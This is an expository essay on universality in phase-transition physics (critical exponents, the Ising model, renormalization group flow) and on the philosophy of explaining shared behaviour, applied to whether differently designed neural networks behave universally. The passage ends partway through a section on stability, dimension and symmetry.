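# Universality explanations and the irrelevance of microscopic detail in neural networks

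## What universality means in physics and in deep learning

Universality means that systems with different small-scale details share the same large-scale behavior. The term comes from the physics of phase transitions, such as the boiling of water or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. During the twentieth century, physicists found that fluids and magnets obey the same numerical laws close to certain transitions, despite having very little in common at the scale of atoms, and they eventually worked out why. Researchers now report that artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, often end up behaving alike even when they differ in design, size and the random numbers they started from. Some researchers also call this universality, but it is less clear how much of the physicists' explanation applies to neural networks.

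### The critical point of a fluid

When the right amount of water is heated in a strong sealed vessel, liquid and vapor stay in contact while the liquid becomes less dense and the vapor becomes denser. At about 647 K (374 °C) their densities become equal, and above that temperature the vessel holds a single fluid with no boundary. The temperature and pressure at which the difference disappears define the critical point. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, traces the subject to 1869, when Thomas Andrews studied this disappearance in carbon dioxide, whose critical temperature of 31 °C is much easier to reach.

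Physicists call the gap between the two densities an order parameter: a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and takes some other value on the other side. In a magnet the order parameter is the net magnetization, which is zero above a critical temperature and appears below it. Close to the critical point the density gap follows a power law,

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{gas}} = \text{constant} \times (T_c - T)^{\beta},$$

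where $T_c$ is the critical temperature and $\beta$ is a critical exponent. The exponent fixes how abruptly the gap closes. Suppose the fluid comes a hundred times closer to $T_c$. If $\beta$ is 1/2, the gap shrinks tenfold; if $\beta$ is 1/3, it shrinks by a factor of about 4.6; if $\beta$ is 1/8, it does not even halve. The constant in front varies from one substance to another. The surprise is that $\beta$ often does not.

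Johannes van der Waals gave the first theory of this behavior in 1873. It is a mean-field theory, which means it treats each molecule as responding to the average effect of the others and ignores local fluctuations. Mean-field theory gives $\beta = 1/2$ for every fluid and for magnets, but Andrews's data already pointed to a value much nearer 1/3. Kadanoff writes that few people worried about the mismatch because no available theory gave any value other than 1/2.

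### Guggenheim's curve

In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared the densities of liquid and vapor in a range of fluids. (Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, counts eight fluids in the plot; Kadanoff speaks of seven.) Guggenheim divided each fluid's temperature by its own critical temperature, and its densities by its own critical density. In those units the measurements from all the fluids fell on a single curve. Physicists call this a data collapse. A university lecture note, *Law of corresponding states*, gives the formulas for the curve:

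$$\frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{gas}}}{\rho_c} \simeq \frac{7}{2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}} + \rho_{\text{gas}}}{2\rho_c} \simeq 1 + \frac{3}{4}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right).$$

So when any of these fluids is ten percent below its critical temperature, its liquid should have about 1.9 times the fluid's density at the critical point, and its vapor about a quarter of that density.

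Guggenheim took the result as support for an older idea, the principle of corresponding states, according to which all fluids have nearly the same phase diagram once each is measured in its own units. This principle requires even the factor 7/2 to be the same for all fluids, whereas universality in the later sense applies only near the critical point and lets such constants differ. A plot in Physics Today (1977) shows helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water falling on one curve after a rescaling that uses two constants particular to each fluid. The extra adjustable constants make agreement easier to get, but the curve now covers substances as different as helium and water.

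### The Ising model and the values of β

The standard theoretical example is a model that contains no molecules at all. The Ising model, which Ernst Ising studied with his adviser Wilhelm Lenz, is a grid with a "spin" $\sigma$ at each site, and each spin can only be $+1$ or $-1$. The probability of a given arrangement of spins is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(K \sum_{\text{neighbors}} \sigma_r \sigma_s + h \sum_r \sigma_r\Big),$$

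where $K$ is the strength of the coupling between neighbors divided by the temperature, and $h$ represents an outside magnetic field. A positive $K$ makes neighboring spins tend to agree. With no outside field, a hot grid has about as many $+1$ spins as $-1$ spins. In two or more dimensions there is a critical temperature below which one sign wins a majority across the whole grid, and the size of that majority is the order parameter. A one-dimensional chain has no such transition. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly, and C. N. Yang then derived its exponent, $\beta = 1/8$.

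In 1971 Kadanoff compared values of $\beta$ for different transitions. The table below lists his values as Batterman reproduces them, along with a modern value for the three-dimensional Ising model.

| Transition | β | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 1/2 | Batterman, from Kadanoff's 1971 data |
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1/8 | same |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid to vapor | 0.35 | same |
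| Helium-4, normal to superfluid | 0.359 | same |
| Ising model, three dimensions, 1971 value | 0.315 | same |
| Ising model, three dimensions, modern value | 0.3264 | computed from Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* |

Chang and colleagues used the conformal bootstrap, a method that narrows down the possible exponents by imposing consistency conditions on any theory that looks the same at every scale. They obtained $\Delta_\sigma = 0.518148806$ and $\Delta_\epsilon = 1.41262528$, which determine how fluctuations in the spins and in the energy, respectively, scale with distance. The exponent is then $\beta = \Delta_\sigma/(3 - \Delta_\epsilon)$.

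The exponent of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon differs from 0.3264 partly because the power law holds strictly only in the limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$. Fits to data farther from $T_c$ give a larger effective exponent, which falls as the temperature gets closer. In *Ising critical exponents in real fluids*, Hocken and Moldover measured xenon, sulfur hexafluoride and carbon dioxide at temperatures within five parts in 100,000 of the critical one (about 0.015 degrees for carbon dioxide) and found exponents close to those of the three-dimensional Ising model. Later results agree well but not perfectly with the model. The measurements collected in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* include 0.327 for a mixture of two fluids, and 0.324 and 0.341 from two studies of the liquid–vapor transition, each with a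 stated uncertainty of 0.002. The 0.341 result exceeds the Ising value by much more than that uncertainty.

Kadanoff's universality hypothesis was that phase transitions fall into a small number of classes, determined by the number of dimensions of the system and the symmetry of its ordered state. Within a class, he wrote, "only the names of the variables are changed." Symmetry here concerns the directions that the order parameter can take. In the Ising model and in a fluid, the order parameter is a single number that can be positive or negative. In other magnets it is an arrow that can turn freely in a plane or in all three dimensions. The hypothesis therefore places a thin magnetic film and a thick block of the same material in different classes, but places the block in the same class as carbon dioxide if its magnetization keeps to one axis. Chemical composition and the exact strength of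 the forces do not affect the exponent, but the range of the forces can. Mean-field theory works well when each particle interacts directly with a great many others.

Superfluid helium shows how easily a system can be put in the wrong universality class. Batterman puts its transition in the same class as ordinary fluids because the exponents in the 1971 table agree within experimental error. Kadanoff puts it with magnets whose spins rotate in a plane, because a superfluid's order parameter is a complex number and so has two components. Kadanoff's classification is standard. Modern calculations give an exponent of about 0.349 for the class Kadanoff chose and 0.326 for the Ising class, which includes ordinary fluids. The table's values of 0.359 and 0.35 were too close and too uncertain to show the difference.

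### How a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. An input such as an image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear operation. The architecture is the fixed wiring plan: a convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, while a transformer lets each part of the input draw on the other parts. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the network's outputs do on the training data. Training begins from random weights $\theta$ and repeats a small correction many times,

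$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

which moves every weight a little in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$; the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Change only the seed and training ends with different weights. The representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity with which the network encodes it, for example the list of values in one of the middle layers.

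Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide deep learning into four ingredients: architecture, data, task and learning rule. They stress that all four are observable. An experimenter can record every weight and every update to it, which nobody can do for the molecules in a kettle. On their account, the obstacle to a theory is the complex way the ingredients interact.

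In the comparison with physics, a network's individual weights and random seed are natural candidates for the microscopic detail, and the choice of architecture is a more ambitious one. Loss, outputs and representations then correspond to large-scale behavior. But scale in a fluid means distance, from the spacing of molecules up to the width of the vessel, and a network has no equally obvious measure of scale.

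### The case for universal phenomena in deep learning

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argued that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They offered five lines of evidence. Four of these are simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, and progress in understanding the settings that govern training. The fifth is that universal phenomena, which they divided into three kinds, appear across different networks and tasks.

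One kind of universality is shared performance across architectures. Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well at computer vision when researchers match their computing power, amount of data and training recipe. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can turn the same noise into nearly the same picture even when their architectures differ.

Another kind of universality is shared statistics in the data. Many sets of images and sounds have power-law spectra and similar structure at several scales, and word frequencies follow a power law (Zipf's law) in many languages. Simon and colleagues connect this to the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a single learning strategy that generalizes on arbitrary data. If one method succeeds on both photographs and prose, the two must share some structure that it exploits. But these statistics are properties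 of the data, so they fit better as part of an explanation for what networks share than as another thing they share.

The remaining kind of universality is shared representations. Networks with different seeds, widths, architectures and even types of data often encode inputs in similar ways, though the degree of similarity depends on the measure used.

Simon and colleagues write that their three kinds of universality "roughly" echo universality in physics. A footnote mentions the renormalization group, the method physicists use to show that most details stop mattering at large scales. It also compares universality to convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems arrive at similar solutions. The two comparisons suggest different explanations. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because that shape works well in water, and this explanation does not require showing that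 the differences between fish and mammals stop mattering. The paper's open problems include identifying the "representation universality classes" and predicting the exponents with which loss falls as networks grow, which no framework can yet do reliably across realistic settings.

### Three strengths of claim

Claims of "universality" vary widely in strength. The weakest is that networks reach comparable scores or have loss curves with the same general shape. The equivalent in physics is van der Waals's theory, which gave all fluids the same kind of critical point but got the exponent wrong. Most of the evidence on shared performance supports only this weakest claim. Two architectures can reach the same accuracy and still make different mistakes.

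A stronger claim is that networks agree quantitatively, so that one number or one curve fits them all within a stated error. Guggenheim's collapse is the model for this kind of agreement. Near-identical images from different diffusion models come closer to this standard than equal test scores do, because the outputs are compared case by case. Quantitative agreement does not explain why the systems agree. Guggenheim had his curve in 1945, but Kenneth Wilson's theory of why the microscopic details don't matter came only in 1971. Agreement can also mislead, as it did when the exponent of superfluid helium seemed to match that of a universality class to which helium does not belong.

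The strongest claim is that the details distinguishing the networks have been shown not to matter. Batterman describes how to show this for magnets by starting with a model in which only neighboring spins interact, then gradually adding an interaction between second neighbors, or changing the forces from those of nickel to those of iron. If the scaling behavior stays the same throughout, the systems along the path belong to one universality class, a set of systems that share a behavior and can be changed into one another without altering it. Such a demonstration gives information about systems that nobody has measured and identifies changes that would alter the shared behavior, such as a change of dimension. For networks, Simon and colleagues can cite proofs of shared representations in some simplified cases, but not in the large models that prompted the comparison with physics.

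This leaves two questions about any claim that trained networks are universal: what it would explain if true, and what evidence would establish it beyond the similarity of the networks tried so far.

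## Why one system behaves as it does, and why a whole class does

Rainbows always show the same pattern of spacing and brightness, although the raindrops that make them vary in size and shape from shower to shower. Batterman uses them to separate two questions. The single-system question is why one system behaves as it does, such as why the bows in a particular rainbow have the spacing they do. The answer might mention the drops in that shower. The class question is why different systems behave alike, such as why rainbows look the same when the showers were so different.

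Batterman suggests that answering the single-system question for every rainbow would still not answer the class question. But if a physicist correctly derives the pattern for each of a thousand rainbows and gets the same result every time, it follows that the thousand rainbows share that pattern. Anything the derivations leave out must therefore be something other than the fact of agreement, and some philosophers doubt that they leave out anything important.

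### Fisher's computer

In a 1983 passage that Batterman quotes, the physicist Michael Fisher discusses the claim that the exponent β depends only on a system's dimension and symmetry. Schrödinger's equation governs the electrons and nuclei in any material, so a large enough computer could in principle solve it for carbon dioxide and calculate the right exponent. Even then, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case." In Fisher's view, a theorist has to explain why dimension and symmetry matter when other features don't, and under what conditions this holds.

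A defender of the computer could reply that one run is a poor test, because its owner could also simulate xenon, iron and invented materials with longer-range forces to find out which changes alter β. That would be valuable, but the results would cover only the cases tried. The owner would expect the next material to fit the pattern only because the earlier ones had.

Deep learning researchers already have something like Fisher's computer, because they can record an entire training run. The record shows in full how one network reached its loss, but it contains nothing about why a network with a different architecture behaves the same way.

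### Five networks with one exponent

Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, divides the subject more finely, into three pairs of question and answer. An invented example shows how they differ. Five networks, A to E, have different architectures: A is a transformer, B is a convolutional network, and the others follow three further designs. Their builders train each design at many sizes and find that the loss always follows

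$$L(N) = L_\infty + c\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the network became. The values of $L_\infty$ and $c$ vary from one design to another, but all five have the same scaling exponent $\alpha$.

| | Question | Answer | Counterfactual question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Why does A have exponent α, and B have exponent α, and so on to E? | Five derivations of α, each from the details of one network | What change to A would give A a different exponent? (And likewise for B to E.) |
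| Common | Why do A to E have the same exponent? | A feature that all five share, with a demonstration that it is enough to produce the same α whatever their other differences | What change would make the five exponents differ from one another? |
| Abstract | Why do networks in general tend to share exponents? | A proof that the mathematical descriptions of many networks converge as someone repeatedly coarse-grains them | What change to a description would make it converge somewhere else? |

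The last column follows the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if other things had been different. Franklin gives the counterfactual questions for the specific and common answers, and the question for the abstract answer extends the idea.

A change can bear on the specific question without bearing on the common one. Suppose that cleaning up the training data raises all five exponents by the same amount. This is highly relevant to why A has the exponent it has, but the five networks still agree, so the change doesn't break their shared behavior. A change that raised only A's exponent would bear on both questions.

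Suppose a team identifies the circuits in network A, which are small groups of connected units that each do a recognizable job, such as matching an opening quotation mark to a closing one. The team finds that larger versions of A have circuits for rarer patterns in the text, and it derives $\alpha$ from how often those patterns occur. This would answer the single-system question well enough to predict how A's exponent would change with different text. But the team would not know whether B has any such circuits, and if B reaches the same exponent in another way, A's circuits can't explain why the two match.

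The team could next analyze B, C, D and E. If pattern frequency appeared in all five derivations, it would be a strong candidate for the feature they share. The team would then need to show that pattern frequency determines $\alpha$ in any network of a certain kind, whatever circuits the network contains. If the five derivations instead relied on five unrelated mechanisms, the agreement would be more puzzling than it was before the networks were analyzed.

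Franklin illustrates this second outcome with a story. A traveller in a foreign country notices that the youngest child in every house sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family tells her that this will make their son taller. Another says it will send more blood to their daughter's head and make her cleverer, a third that it keeps their child's head cool, and a fourth that it stops the smell of dinner from waking their child. Each family has answered her question about its own child, but she still doesn't know why the whole country does it. She will probably suspect that the practice comes from a custom and that the families came up with their reasons afterwards.

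### What a common answer has to show

Naming a feature the networks share is not enough to explain why they behave alike. All five run on electricity, but nobody thinks this determines their exponent. Franklin therefore requires us to show that the shared feature is sufficient for the shared behavior, which amounts to showing that the remaining differences don't matter.

Microscopic details that "don't matter" still matter in one sense. If the forces between water molecules were different enough, water would not flow as it does. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, uses the term conditional irrelevance for the sense in which they don't. Some large-scale variables, such as a fluid's pressure, density and velocity, affect the behavior in question. The small-scale details are conditionally irrelevant if, once those variables are fixed, changing the details in any way compatible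 with the fixed values makes no difference to the behavior. Randomly scrambling the weights of network A would ruin its performance, so the weights are relevant in the ordinary sense. The architecture could still be irrelevant to $\alpha$ in Woodward's sense, if swapping designs never changed the exponent as long as the data and the training method stayed the same. Woodward adds that this independence comes in degrees and holds only for particular effects, so architecture might be irrelevant to $\alpha$ and still make a large difference to $c$.

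### Linking an abstract result to actual systems

Physicists usually illustrate the abstract answer with a diagram in which many paths through a space of possible systems flow to the same point. Batterman explains universality in this way. Franklin accepts that such a result can explain universality, but only if someone connects the paths on the diagram to the systems that actually behave alike. Similarly, the general claim that "communities tend to share cultural practices" would not satisfy a traveller unless she could establish, at least in principle, that it applies to the country she is visiting.

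For the five networks, the abstract answer might be a theorem that a large family of idealized networks approaches a single scaling law as the networks grow. To get from this theorem to A and B, someone has to say which member of the family represents a transformer with a particular training recipe, which represents a convolutional network, and why the idealizations don't invalidate the conclusion. Otherwise, the theorem might be true of every network in the family and still not apply to the five trained networks.

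The link is hard to make even in physics. Franklin points out that physicists generally cannot write down the mathematical terms that distinguish one real member of a universality class from another, so they can match the converging paths to real substances only in principle. (Franklin also argues that the version of the renormalization group that averages over blocks of spins fails to provide the link at all, which Batterman denies.) In practice, physicists can give a common answer by identifying the symmetry and dimension that the substances share and showing that any further terms would be irrelevant near the critical point. Franklin also notes that neither a common nor an abstract answer has to use the renormalization group, since any method that separates relevant details from irrelevant ones would do. This is important for networks because nobody knows in advance which method is right.

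### Multiple realizability

Philosophers call a similar problem outside physics multiple realizability. The same higher-level property can have many different physical bases. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used this to argue that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a check. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Reducing Gresham's law to physics, in Fodor's sense, would require further laws matching each economic term to a single physical kind, and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such laws exist.

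Fodor wanted to show that economics can't be reduced to physics. In a 2000 paper, Batterman asked how multiple realizability is possible, meaning how one property can have many different physical bases, and he treated universality in physics as a case of it. Fluids and magnets are different physical bases for the same critical behavior, and physicists have explained why the differences between them don't affect the critical exponents. Batterman concluded that science can explain why a property has many physical bases without reducing the property to any of them.

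Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, defends the reductionist side. Take a higher-level law, "if P then Q", where P has the physical bases $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and Q has the bases $B_1, \dots, B_n$. Physics supplies a separate law for each case, and the higher-level law follows:

$$A_i \to B_i \ \text{ for each } i, \qquad P \leftrightarrow (A_1 \lor \dots \lor A_n), \qquad Q \leftrightarrow (B_1 \lor \dots \lor B_n), \qquad \text{so } P \to Q.$$

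Fodor would object that a law can't contain a long string of "or"s, but Sober sees no good reason for this rule. The law that water boils above 100 °C at a certain pressure also covers a long list of cases, such as 101 °C and 102 °C. Sober considers it a matter of taste whether a list of cases explains less well than a single unified account, since some people want to know what the cases have in common and others how they differ. Unity counts as evidence when scientists choose between rival theories, but here both accounts are true and the only issue is which one to offer.

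Sober is right that the detail can be useful. In one of his examples, cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. The two might carry different risks and cause tumors that respond to different treatments, which a doctor who knew only that smoking causes cancer would miss. Similarly, five derivations of $\alpha$ could show that network A's power law will break down at a size where network B's will still hold.

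But in Sober's boiling water example, a defender of Fodor could say that water boils by the same kind of process at 101 °C and at 102 °C, whereas the different bases of P may lead to Q in quite different ways. Sober accepts this and replies that the list can still be a law. That may be so, but the list leaves out whether the cases work in the same way, which is what someone asking the class question wants to know. Franklin (2020), in *Can Multiple Realisation be Explained?*, similarly argues that different explanations answer different questions, and that a system-by-system account only restates that the property has many bases. The philosopher Lauren Ross also objects that Sober's analysis deals with individual occurrences, while the multiple realizability argument is strongest when it concerns types.

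Franklin nevertheless thinks that reductionists can answer the class question, and gives the example of electrical conduction in lithium, sodium, potassium and the other alkali metals. These metals differ in density, melting point and resistivity, but they all have a single, loosely held outer electron per atom and a regular crystal lattice, which together let the outer electrons move through the whole metal. They also have different numbers of inner electrons, but these sit in stable, filled shells and stay put at low temperatures. Their nuclei differ too, but always form a lattice through which the outer electrons can travel. This explanation refers only to atoms and electrons, yet it shows why the metals behave alike. To reach it, Franklin also had to look at how individual metals work. Accounts of single systems can therefore supply much of the material for a common answer, even though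 a list of them is not itself a common answer.

### When there may be nothing more to explain

The reductionist has a better reply than an appeal to taste, which is that the agreement is sometimes a coincidence. In that case, five separate derivations explain everything there is to explain, and it is a mistake to keep looking for a common feature. Franklin concedes that a coincidence or statistical fluke weakens the demand for an explanation. A common explanation, unlike separate ones, is incompatible with coincidence, so asking why the whole class behaves alike already assumes that the agreement is more than luck.

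That assumption is safer when the systems agree closely and were chosen in advance. Suppose that the exponents of unrelated architectures would be scattered evenly over some range, and that experimenters treat exponents as equal if they differ by less than a tenth of that range. Five architectures chosen in advance would then all agree by luck about once in 2,200 attempts. If the measurements were so rough that exponents within half the range of each other counted as equal, all five would agree by luck almost one time in five. Even under the stricter standard, a researcher who tries fifty architectures is certain to find five that agree.

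A sixth network would help to settle the matter. The five derivations give no reason to expect any particular exponent from it. An explanation based on the feature the five networks share gives a reason to expect $\alpha$ if the sixth network also has that feature, but not if it lacks it.

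## How the renormalization group shows that details do not matter

To explain why different systems behave alike, we have to separate the features they must share from those that can differ. Physicists do this with the renormalization group (RG). They replace the description of a system with a coarser one, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat, tracking which features grow and which fade. (Despite the name, these steps don't form a mathematical group, because coarse-graining discards information and generally has no inverse.) The simplest application is to sums of random numbers, where the calculation takes only a few lines.

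### Adding up random numbers

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random numbers approximately follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, almost regardless of the distribution the individual numbers come from. Jona-Lasinio (2000), in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, treats this as an RG result. One step takes two independent draws from the same distribution, adds them and divides by $\sqrt{2}$:

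$$x' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Adding the two numbers is the coarse-graining step, because it replaces them with one, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ is the rescaling step. After $n$ steps, $x'$ is the sum of $2^n$ draws divided by $2^{n/2}$.

Statisticians describe the shape of a distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance; the third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are. Cumulants of independent numbers add up, so the sum of two draws has twice each cumulant of a single draw. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ then divides the $k$-th cumulant by $2^{k/2}$. A full step therefore gives

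$$\kappa_k' = 2^{1-k/2}\,\kappa_k.$$

The table shows how two very different distributions change over ten steps, which together sum 1,024 draws. One is the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time between radioactive decays, and the other is a fair coin flip scored as $+1$ or $-1$. Skewness and excess kurtosis are the third and fourth cumulants in units of the standard deviation, and both are zero for a Gaussian.

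| Feature | Factor per step | Exponential: start | Exponential: after ten steps | Coin: start | Coin: after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0.71 | 2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.5 | 6 | 0.006 | −2 | −0.002 |

The mean is relevant, which in RG language means that it grows under repeated coarse-graining. Skewness, kurtosis and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant, because they shrink. The variance stays the same, so it is called marginal. Subtracting the mean at the start keeps it at zero, and both distributions then approach the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Another coarse-graining step leaves that Gaussian unchanged, so it is a fixed point. Each variance has its own Gaussian fixed point, and a distribution approaches the one whose variance matches its own.

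The factors are the same for every distribution that has these cumulants, including those nobody has sampled. Jona-Lasinio finds the same factors by starting with a slightly deformed Gaussian and calculating how one step changes the deformation. Physicists also use this approach to study critical points.

### Distributions that end up elsewhere

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the rescaling. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, divide the sum of two draws by an arbitrary number $a$, which multiplies the mean by $2/a$ and the variance by $2/a^2$. When $a = 2$, each step is ordinary averaging, which leaves the mean unchanged and halves the variance, so the distribution narrows toward a spike at its mean. The variance is therefore irrelevant to where an average settles, but it still matters for how sums fluctuate.

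Some distributions produce extreme values so often that their variance is infinite. The best known is the Cauchy distribution. The average of two Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so averaging a million of them is no better than taking one. The Cauchy distribution is therefore a fixed point for $a = 2$. Calvo and colleagues obtain a family of such fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, by setting $a = 2^{1/\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, where $\alpha = 2$ gives the Gaussian. When $\alpha$ is less than 2, the chance of a draw larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$, and any distribution whose tails fall off in the same way, with the same balance between left and right, belongs to the same class once it is suitably centered. A change in the far tail can therefore move a distribution to another class, even though it might never show up in a modest sample, while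 the middle can change a great deal without affecting the class.

The class also depends on which behavior we study. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, applies nearly the same procedure to the largest of many draws instead of their sum, and obtains three classes. Sums of exponential draws approach a Gaussian, but their maximum approaches a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.

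The central limit theorem also requires the draws to be independent, or nearly so. Spins in a hot magnet are close enough to independent for the theorem to work. At the critical temperature they are not, and Jona-Lasinio describes a critical point as a place where the theorem fails. In the three-dimensional Ising model at this temperature, the total of $N$ spins fluctuates by roughly $N^{0.83}$ instead of $N^{0.5}$, which for a million spins is about 90,000 instead of 1,000, up to a constant factor. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that it is then necessary to group the variables differently and use a different limit theorem.

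### Blocks of spins

For a magnet, the counterpart of a probability distribution is a Hamiltonian, a formula for the energy of every arrangement of spins. We can write it as a list of couplings, each divided by the temperature. These include $K_1$ between nearest neighbors, $K_2$ between second neighbors, and others that link four spins at once. Each possible list is a point in a space of possible systems. The Ising model is the part of this space where everything except $K_1$ and the external field $h$ is zero.

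In 1966 Kadanoff proposed a way to coarse-grain such a system. In his illustration, a square grid of 81 spins becomes nine blocks of nine, and each block gets a single spin that follows the majority. The block spins are three times as far apart as the original ones, so the physicist shrinks all lengths by a factor of three. The hard part is finding couplings for the new grid that reproduce the large-scale behavior of the old one. Mainwood (2006) explains in *Is More Different?* that the blocking rule already determines these couplings, because it fixes the probability of every arrangement of block spins.

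A one-dimensional chain is simple enough to do exactly. If we keep every second spin and sum over the possible values of the rest, the new coupling obeys

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2.$$

Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At larger and larger scales, the chain looks like a row of unconnected spins. The same happens at any temperature above absolute zero, so the chain has no phase transition.

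The same trick fails in two dimensions. *Renormalization group theory* (Fisher, 1998) describes a square grid that starts with only nearest-neighbor couplings. A single step produces couplings between second and third neighbors, and among four spins, six spins and every larger even number. Kadanoff had assumed that one new coupling between neighboring blocks would be enough. Wilson instead allowed for every possible coupling from the start, so each step takes one point in the space of possible couplings to another point in the same space. The paths formed by many steps make up the RG flow.

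Where a path ends depends on the correlation length, the distance over which spins tend to align. With blocks three spins wide, each step divides this length, measured in grid spacings, by three. At a fixed point the length must stay the same when divided by three, so it is either zero or infinite. A magnet above its critical temperature flows to a fixed point where the spins are independent, and one below it flows to a fixed point where they are all aligned. Exactly at the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite, which strictly requires an infinite system, and the path can end at a critical fixed point. The paths of two magnets just above and just below that temperature stay close for many steps before they diverge.

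Nothing guarantees that the critical paths will end at a fixed point. Fisher says that in principle they could be chaotic. He adds that there is no standard recipe for designing a good transformation, and that failure to find a fixed point often means only that someone chose a poor transformation. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, points out that Kadanoff's argument for universality across different lattices assumes that the lattices all converge to the same fixed point.

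### Which couplings grow

Close to a fixed point $K^*$, a step acts on small deviations almost linearly, so a matrix $T$ describes it:

$$K_a' - K_a^* \approx \sum_b T_{ab}\,(K_b - K_b^*).$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix pick out combinations of couplings, $u_i$, that a step simply multiplies by a number. If the step enlarges the scale by a factor $\ell$, then

$$u_i' = \ell^{\,y_i}\, u_i.$$

A combination is relevant if $y_i$ is positive, irrelevant if it is negative and marginal if it is zero.

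The two relevant combinations in the three-dimensional Ising class are the distance from the critical temperature, $t = (T - T_c)/T_c$, with $y_t \approx 1.587$, and the external field $h$, with $y_h \approx 2.482$. Both exponents follow from the results of Chang and colleagues. Doubling the scale therefore multiplies $t$ by about 3 and $h$ by about 5.6. The irrelevant combination that shrinks most slowly has $y \approx -0.83$, so a doubling multiplies it by about 0.56.

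The irrelevant couplings shrink with each doubling, but $t$ grows and eventually carries the system away from the fixed point. In a fluid ten percent from its critical temperature, $t$ reaches 1 after only about two doublings, when the most persistent irrelevant coupling still has roughly 30 percent of its original strength. Hocken and Moldover made their measurements at five parts in 100,000 from the critical temperature, where $t$ takes about nine doublings to reach 1 and that coupling falls to about 0.6 percent. Exponents fitted to data farther from the critical point come out slightly wrong because the irrelevant couplings have not shrunk enough.

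Nickel and iron have different critical temperatures, so an experimenter must tune each metal separately to make $t$ zero. Once the relevant combinations are zero, every system whose path leads to the same fixed point has the same exponents. Batterman therefore identifies a universality class with the fixed point's basin of attraction, the set of systems that flow to it. According to Kadanoff, the members also share the way distant parts of the system are correlated.

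Marginal couplings can be an exception. They neither grow nor shrink under renormalization, so they can make the exponents vary continuously from one system to another. Kadanoff gives the example of two Ising models that occupy the same space and interact.

### Where the exponents come from

The exponent $\beta$ follows from $y_t$ and $y_h$. In $d$ dimensions, a block whose sides are $\ell$ times longer contains $\ell^d$ spins. The free energy per spin, from which physicists calculate all the thermodynamic properties, must therefore satisfy

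$$f(t, h) = \ell^{-d} f(\ell^{\,y_t} t,\ \ell^{\,y_h} h)$$

near the critical point. The magnetization $M$ is, apart from its sign, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $h$, so with no outside field

$$M(t) = \ell^{\,y_h - d}\, M(\ell^{\,y_t} t).$$

We are free to choose $\ell$. Choosing it so that $\ell^{\,y_t}|t| = 1$ turns the last factor into a constant and leaves

$$M \propto |t|^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{d - y_h}{y_t}.$$

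In two dimensions the Ising model has $y_t = 1$ and $y_h = 15/8$, which gives Yang's value of $\beta = 1/8$. The same formula gives the modern Ising value of 0.326 in three dimensions. The constant in front of the power law depends on the system's initial couplings, but $\beta$ depends only on the fixed point.

This derivation can fail. In five dimensions, $y_t = 2$ and $y_h = 7/2$, so the formula gives $\beta = 3/4$, but the correct value is the mean-field value, 1/2. Fisher traces such failures to what he calls a dangerous irrelevant variable. In Lev Landau's mean-field theory, the magnetization below the critical temperature is proportional to $1/\sqrt{a}$, where $a$ is a coupling that is irrelevant in five dimensions. The magnetization goes to infinity as $a$ shrinks to zero, so $a$ affects the answer however small it gets. Showing that a detail doesn't matter therefore requires showing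 both that the detail fades and that the behavior in question approaches a finite, nonzero value as the detail disappears.

### Stability, dimension and symmetry

Batterman says an explanation of universality has to show why phase transitions are stable when the microscopic details change and why universality classes depend on dimension and symmetry.

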